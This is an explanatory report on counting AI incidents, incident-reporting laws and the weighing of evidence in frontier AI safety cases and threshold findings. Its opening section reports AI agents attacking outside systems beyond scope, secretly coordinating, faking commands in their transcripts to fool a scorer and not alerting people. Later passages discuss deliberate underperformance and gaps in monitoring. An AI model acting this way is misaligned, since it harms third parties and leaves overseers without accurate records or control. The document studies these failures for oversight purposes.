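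The evidence makes it unlikely that the agents attacked only to steal answers, because they could already produce the answers themselves and they repeatedly mentioned the scorer in their reasoning. It doesn't rule out stealing answers as a motive for some of them.

### Earlier beliefs that the incident excluded

The investigation ruled out several general claims about AI agents. The table lists each claim, the evidence against it, and a related question that the incident left open.

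| Earlier belief | What the investigators found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that a developer keeps separate cannot work together | About 1,200 found a way to communicate | How often this happens in other settings |
| Agents attack outside systems only if they misunderstand their task | Many wrote that the attack was out of scope and continued | Whether they would do something more harmful |
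| A transcript faithfully records what an agent did | At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands | Whether larger falsifications escaped notice |
| An agent that sees others misbehave will alert a person | Three to six considered it, and none did | Whether agents would use an easy way to report |

The faked commands weaken other evidence. The investigators found them in about 7% of the transcripts, and all were small, obvious tests. Their automated search missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably higher. An auditor who relies on transcripts now needs reason to believe that the agents could not alter them.

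The incident also shows that OpenAI's monitoring at the time could not be relied on to stop such an attack. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

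None of this shows that the products OpenAI sells would have done the same. OpenAI claims in its report that the safeguards in those products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think one of these safeguards, a set of classifiers for cyberattacks, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their scope. The claim is therefore plausible, but they did not verify it.

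### Late discoveries and searches of old logs

An incident can remain uncounted for months. One incident involving a Medicare portal happened in June 2026. The developer learned of it in August, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 10 to 15 weeks after it happened. Any public count of June's incidents made in July or August would have been too low by at least one.

Analysts can correct for reporting delays if they know how long reports usually take. If half of all incidents become public within three months, 10 known incidents from three months ago suggest that about 20 will eventually become public. This correction works only for incidents that someone will eventually find, and it fails when developers suddenly start searching harder.

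Such searches followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed their own incidents, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both found their systems had broken into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. A count of April's incidents would therefore have been higher in August than in June, even though the same events had taken place.

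The number of disclosures is a poor way to compare developers. Suppose one company finds and discloses ten incidents, which are half of its total, while another finds and discloses four, which are a tenth of its total. The first has had about 20 incidents and the second about 40, but the second looks safer in the news. To compare them, a reader would need to know which logs each company searched, for which dates, and what share of planted incidents the search detected.

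Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If outsiders found a random sample of a company's incidents, the share that the company had already disclosed would estimate its reporting rate. But outsiders mostly find incidents that leave traces on public websites, so their sample is unlikely to be random.

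### California's figure of 80

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. NPR reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

Sources describe the 80 incidents differently. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office as describing "at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that visited a forbidden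 website and did nothing there could count as a loss of control.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), he described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

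If the state has described OpenAI's admission accurately, the admission is strong evidence that losses of control happened repeatedly, because a company has little reason to exaggerate them. But it doesn't give a rate, which depends on the number of test runs. Eighty cases in 100 million runs would be a rate 100 times lower than 80 in a million. It is also unclear from the state's account whether OpenAI found nearly all such cases or only the obvious ones. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

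The two sides also give different accounts of how the Hugging Face attack was discovered. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it told Hugging Face of the probable connection the next day. In both accounts, OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was happening, which is the most important fact for judging its monitoring at the time.

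### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting laws could provide more consistent counts, but each covers only the incidents that meet its definition.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
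| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models adds reporting deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

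California's definition is narrower in most respects. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, if these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

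The best-known incident of 2026, the Hugging Face attack, might not meet that definition. None of the published reports on it describes a death, an injury or damage on that scale, so the deception category is the most likely to apply. The agents faked commands in their own transcripts, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU definition, the answer would depend largely on whether the damage to Hugging Face counted as serious harm to property.

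Deadlines under these laws generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so in the Medicare portal case, the time between June and August would not count as late reporting, even if the incident met a legal definition. A developer that searches its logs less often can discover incidents later without missing a deadline.

The same 80 losses of control could produce very different totals. A database that accepts any loss of control would list all of them. Under the OECD's terms, those that caused no actual harm could count only as hazards. California might receive no reports. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports it receives. Even if a summary listed no incidents, there could have been any number of losses of control that hurt nobody and involved no deception, because the law doesn't require developers to report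 them.

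## Combining the evidence and deciding that a risk is ruled out

Anyone deciding whether to release a system usually has several kinds of evidence, such as a clean test run, an outside audit, the developer's own results and a period without reported incidents. Multiplying their likelihood ratios combines this evidence correctly only if the sources are independent given whether the system is safe. Among unsafe systems, passing one check must not make a system more likely to pass another, and the same must hold among safe ones.

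Suppose three checks each miss one unsafe system in five and never raise a false alarm. If they are independent, an unsafe system passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But suppose one unsafe system in ten passes all three for a shared reason, for example because every check uses the same judge model and the judge can't recognise the harm. Each check still misses 20% of unsafe systems overall, so it must miss one in nine of the others. The chance of passing all three is then

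0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%

An assessor who began with a 50% probability that the system was unsafe would end at 9.2% instead of 0.8%. The first clean result still has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, but the second has a ratio of 0.56, because 56% of the unsafe systems that pass the first check also pass the second. The third has a ratio of 0.91, so it adds almost nothing.

Measuring each check's hit rate separately can't reveal a shared blind spot, because the rate is 80% with or without one. The assessor has to run all three checks on the same positive controls and count how many pass every check. Out of 100 faulty systems, about one would pass all three if the checks were independent, and about ten would if they shared the blind spot.

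Checks that miss different unsafe systems catch more of them together than checks whose failures are independent. If two checks each miss a fifth of unsafe systems but never the same ones, no unsafe system passes both. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for the value of varied evidence. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first but expected if the claim were true.

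### How a safety case arranges the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The person writing a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

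Barrett and colleagues give a hypothetical case for the claim that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This rests on three narrower claims: that the developer can detect the attack in one day, revise the safety case in five and shut the system down in one. It also needs a side-claim that no time is lost between these steps. Otherwise, all three claims could be true and the process could still take ten days.

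Safety engineers call a doubt about any part of the argument a defeater. Suppose the evidence for the claim of a one-day shutdown is a successful drill. Records of a real shutdown that took three days would contradict the claim. An unreliable clock would cast doubt on the evidence. If the drill took place on a quiet afternoon and everyone had been warned, the evidence could be accurate and still not support the claim about a real emergency. The author has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

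Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for treating a safety case as a justification written after development. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, and testing is only one part of the argument that they are safe. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already taken. They see a similar worry in Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start.

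### Probabilities, counts and judgements

A reader of a safety case needs to know how confident to be in its main claim. One way to express that confidence is to give each part of the argument a probability of being correct and combine the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues use two methods from Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases in general. The product method multiplies the probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 1.

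The seven-day argument has seven parts that need a probability. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each part needs a probability of about 99.3% by either method. If each part has a probability of 95%, multiplying the probabilities gives only 70% confidence in the conclusion, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 65%. A full safety case has many more parts, so Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach high confidence this way.

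They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it. The chance that at least one part is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so 65% is a valid lower limit on confidence in the conclusion however the doubts are related. If all seven parts would be wrong in exactly the same circumstances, that confidence would be 95%. Shared causes of error therefore raise confidence in an argument where every part must hold, although they lower it when several checks are meant to back each other up.

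Another approach is to count doubts. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed reporting how many of the identified defeaters the evidence has eliminated, for example 9 out of 12. The count helps a team track its progress and requires no probabilities. But it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, changes if someone splits one doubt into three, and leaves out any doubt that nobody has raised.

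The third option is structured judgement, in which assessors answer set questions and grade the evidence in words. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is an outside review of a real safety case that used this approach. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. It said that a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and that its tests indicated Gemini lacked both.

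The reviewers graded the evidence on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini did not reliably show such stealth on the tests, but only weak confirmation that it would lack this ability in use. Their grades for situational awareness were similar. Lacking either ability would be enough for safety under Google DeepMind's theory, so the safety conclusion should hold even if one set of tests is wrong. However, the reviewers found no proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, which could make both sets of results wrong at once.

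The reviewers also challenged the theory with two accidents that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss is a weak counterexample because the reviewers set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. The CrowdStrike case is better evidence that one accepted change can do enormous damage, but a model that intended harm would still have to get its change accepted.

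The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case in a release decision. The safety case may have been a research exercise, in which case some of the gaps they found matter less.

### Are the numbers spurious?

Many safety engineers think that probabilities make a safety case look more precise than it is. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found that proponents of numerical methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing whether they worked, and that some of the methods produced implausible results. In separate interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

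Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids these problems because assessors apply it only after they have found the argument sound, and because its estimates are conservative. But they accept that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest parts. They therefore concede much of the objection, since a release decision needs an absolute figure.

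Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues chose not to publish likelihood ratios in their review because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but they apply equally to a verdict in words, because anyone who releases a system on "moderate confirmation" is acting as if the risk were below some level. An assessor can instead calculate the result for a range of plausible inputs. The exact figures don't matter if the decision is the same throughout the range, and if it changes, the assessor knows which figure needs better evidence.

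Kaur suggests a more limited use of numbers, in which a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than all its evidence together could justify. She hasn't worked out how to add up the limits for different kinds of evidence, such as test results and expert opinions, and isn't sure the idea would work for real safety cases.

### How strong the evidence must be

The required strength depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let p be the probability that the system is unsafe. Measured in needless delays, releasing the system has an expected cost of p × L, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − p. Releasing is the cheaper choice only if

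p / (1 − p) < 1 / L

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, the odds must be below 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. Since the evidence multiplies the starting odds, it must satisfy

likelihood ratio < 1 / (L × starting odds)

If L is 100 and the starting odds are even, the evidence must reach a ratio of 0.01, or 6.6 bits. Three independent checks with a combined ratio of 0.008 would be enough. If the same checks share a blind spot, their combined ratio is 0.101, which is too weak at about ten times the required ratio, so the release decision could depend entirely on whether someone had tested for the blind spot.

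The table shows the ratio that the evidence must reach for other values.

| Probability that the system is unsafe beforehand | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

If the figure is above 1, the rule permits release without further evidence. A developer can therefore meet the standard by assuming a low starting probability or a low L, so a report should state both values.

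Choosing L is a value judgement, and the people affected may disagree about it. A developer loses revenue from a delay, while much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on others, so its L may be lower than the public's. A developer could also release the system with limited access. If that would cut the harm from an unsafe system to a tenth, L would fall from 100 to 10 and the required ratio would rise to 0.1, but the developer would then need evidence that the limits work.

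*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites European rules that already require companies to give their reasons for proceeding with a release. This is a weaker requirement than meeting a stated probability threshold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds the requirement that the person who decides must understand the system, its setting and why the evidence is sufficient. An executive who sees only a final figure of 1% couldn't tell whether it depends on the checks being independent.

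### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" finding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

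On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI did not have to show that Astra met either of the level's two criteria to reach this conclusion, because ruling out the level would have required showing that Astra met neither.

The evidence was preliminary. OpenAI cited expert judgement and a few days of internal evaluations but published no scores. Strong evidence that Astra failed against well-protected targets, even with good tools and skilled elicitation, could have changed the finding. OpenAI did not say which results would have been enough.

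Although the finding left the question open, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Acting early makes sense when L is high, because waiting for proof would have meant weeks of work with a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

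OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

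These successes are strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but weaker evidence that Astra met the exact criterion, which requires success against "many" systems without human intervention. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and did not explain how much the experts had guided the model. A sceptic could have argued for a lower level if OpenAI had needed to prove that Astra met every word of the criterion, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

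The release decision then depended on a different claim, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the burden was again on showing safety. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5%, but a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past them.

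OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in this announcement, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's attack rate.

### Anthropic's findings on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had come to the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*.

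The wording of the threshold affects this result. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic once described CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised threshold, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that greatly helped a moderately resourced team without being able to replace those specialists might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

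Anthropic often supports its findings by comparing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This is an efficient argument if the developer tested the earlier model thoroughly. But if the finding about the earlier model was wrong, every finding that relies on it could be wrong for the same reason.

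A model can also be weaker overall but stronger in the area that matters, or the reverse. Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5 on many evaluations, but in *Claude Opus 5* thezvi considers it less capable at the most worrying cyber and biological tasks, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Comparing models on those tasks is therefore more useful than comparing their overall ability.

Some findings rest largely on opinion. The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* describes how benchmarks had become too easy to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an autonomy threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. Colleagues who use the same model and see the same results are likely to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their answers were 0.5, the design effect would reduce the 16 opinions to the equivalent of about two independent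 ones.

The same evidence can lead to different findings under different burdens of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 20% probability that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that requires proof of crossing would report "not crossed", while one that rules out crossing only when its probability is below 1% would report "cannot rule out". The gentic.news article argues that thresholds requiring proof of crossing are biased towards "not crossed" and recommends intermediate warning levels. It also reports that Anthropic applied protections for both thresholds to Mythos 5 despite its finding on CB-2, so a mistake in that finding would do less damage than if the protections had depended on it.

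### When a finding expires

Developers keep changing their systems after an audit. If each update has an independent chance r of invalidating a finding, the chance that at least one of k updates does so is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If each update has a 2% chance of making the finding no longer apply, the chance after twenty updates is 33%. An auditor who accepts at most a 5% chance would have to repeat the work after two updates, because a third would raise it to 5.9%.

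When a finding becomes invalid, the old evidence no longer applies, but the system hasn't necessarily become unsafe. This can still matter quickly under a strict standard. Suppose the evidence has lowered the probability that a system is unsafe from 50% to just under 1%, and an invalidated finding would return it to 50%. After one update, the probability is about 2%, which is too high for release when L is 100.

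Quick tests after each update can let people rely on a finding for longer. If the tests detect 60% of the updates that would invalidate the finding, and the auditor then repeats the relevant work, the chance that an update invalidates it undetected falls from 2% to 0.8%. Over twenty updates, the chance that this happens at least once falls from 33% to about 15%. The 2% is hard to estimate, but developers could measure it by repeating full audits after a sample of updates and counting how often the conclusion changed.

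Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them fails. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with continuous automated checks of things that change quickly, such as the system's configuration. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger additional reviews. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a finding can become outdated even when the developer changes nothing, because users adapt to the system and find new uses for it.

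The events that should trigger a new audit depend on the assumptions behind the original finding.

| Event | Assumption that may fail | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | The tested model is the one in use | Tests of capability and behaviour |
| The system gets new tools or longer tasks | The tests match the conditions of use | Tests in the new setting |
| Someone finds a better elicitation method | The auditors brought out the system's full ability | Capability tests with the new method |
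| A serious incident occurs | The audit would have found such a fault | The audit's hit rate and the affected finding |
| The developer changes a safeguard or who has access | The remaining risk is acceptable | Tests of the safeguards and the release decision |

A model can be put to new uses within weeks of its release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An agent that runs continuously has many more opportunities to fail than a model that answers one request, so a harm rate per request would not apply to it. Incidents can also weaken earlier conclusions. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed part of its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

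A fixed validity period is useful when nobody notices a triggering event, but it can be too long. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model doesn't reach an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that the safety case relies on the absence of some abilities that developers are deliberately improving, such as situational awareness, which also makes a product more useful. They recommend that a safety case specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it, so that a developer who sees that behaviour has to reopen the case before the next scheduled test.
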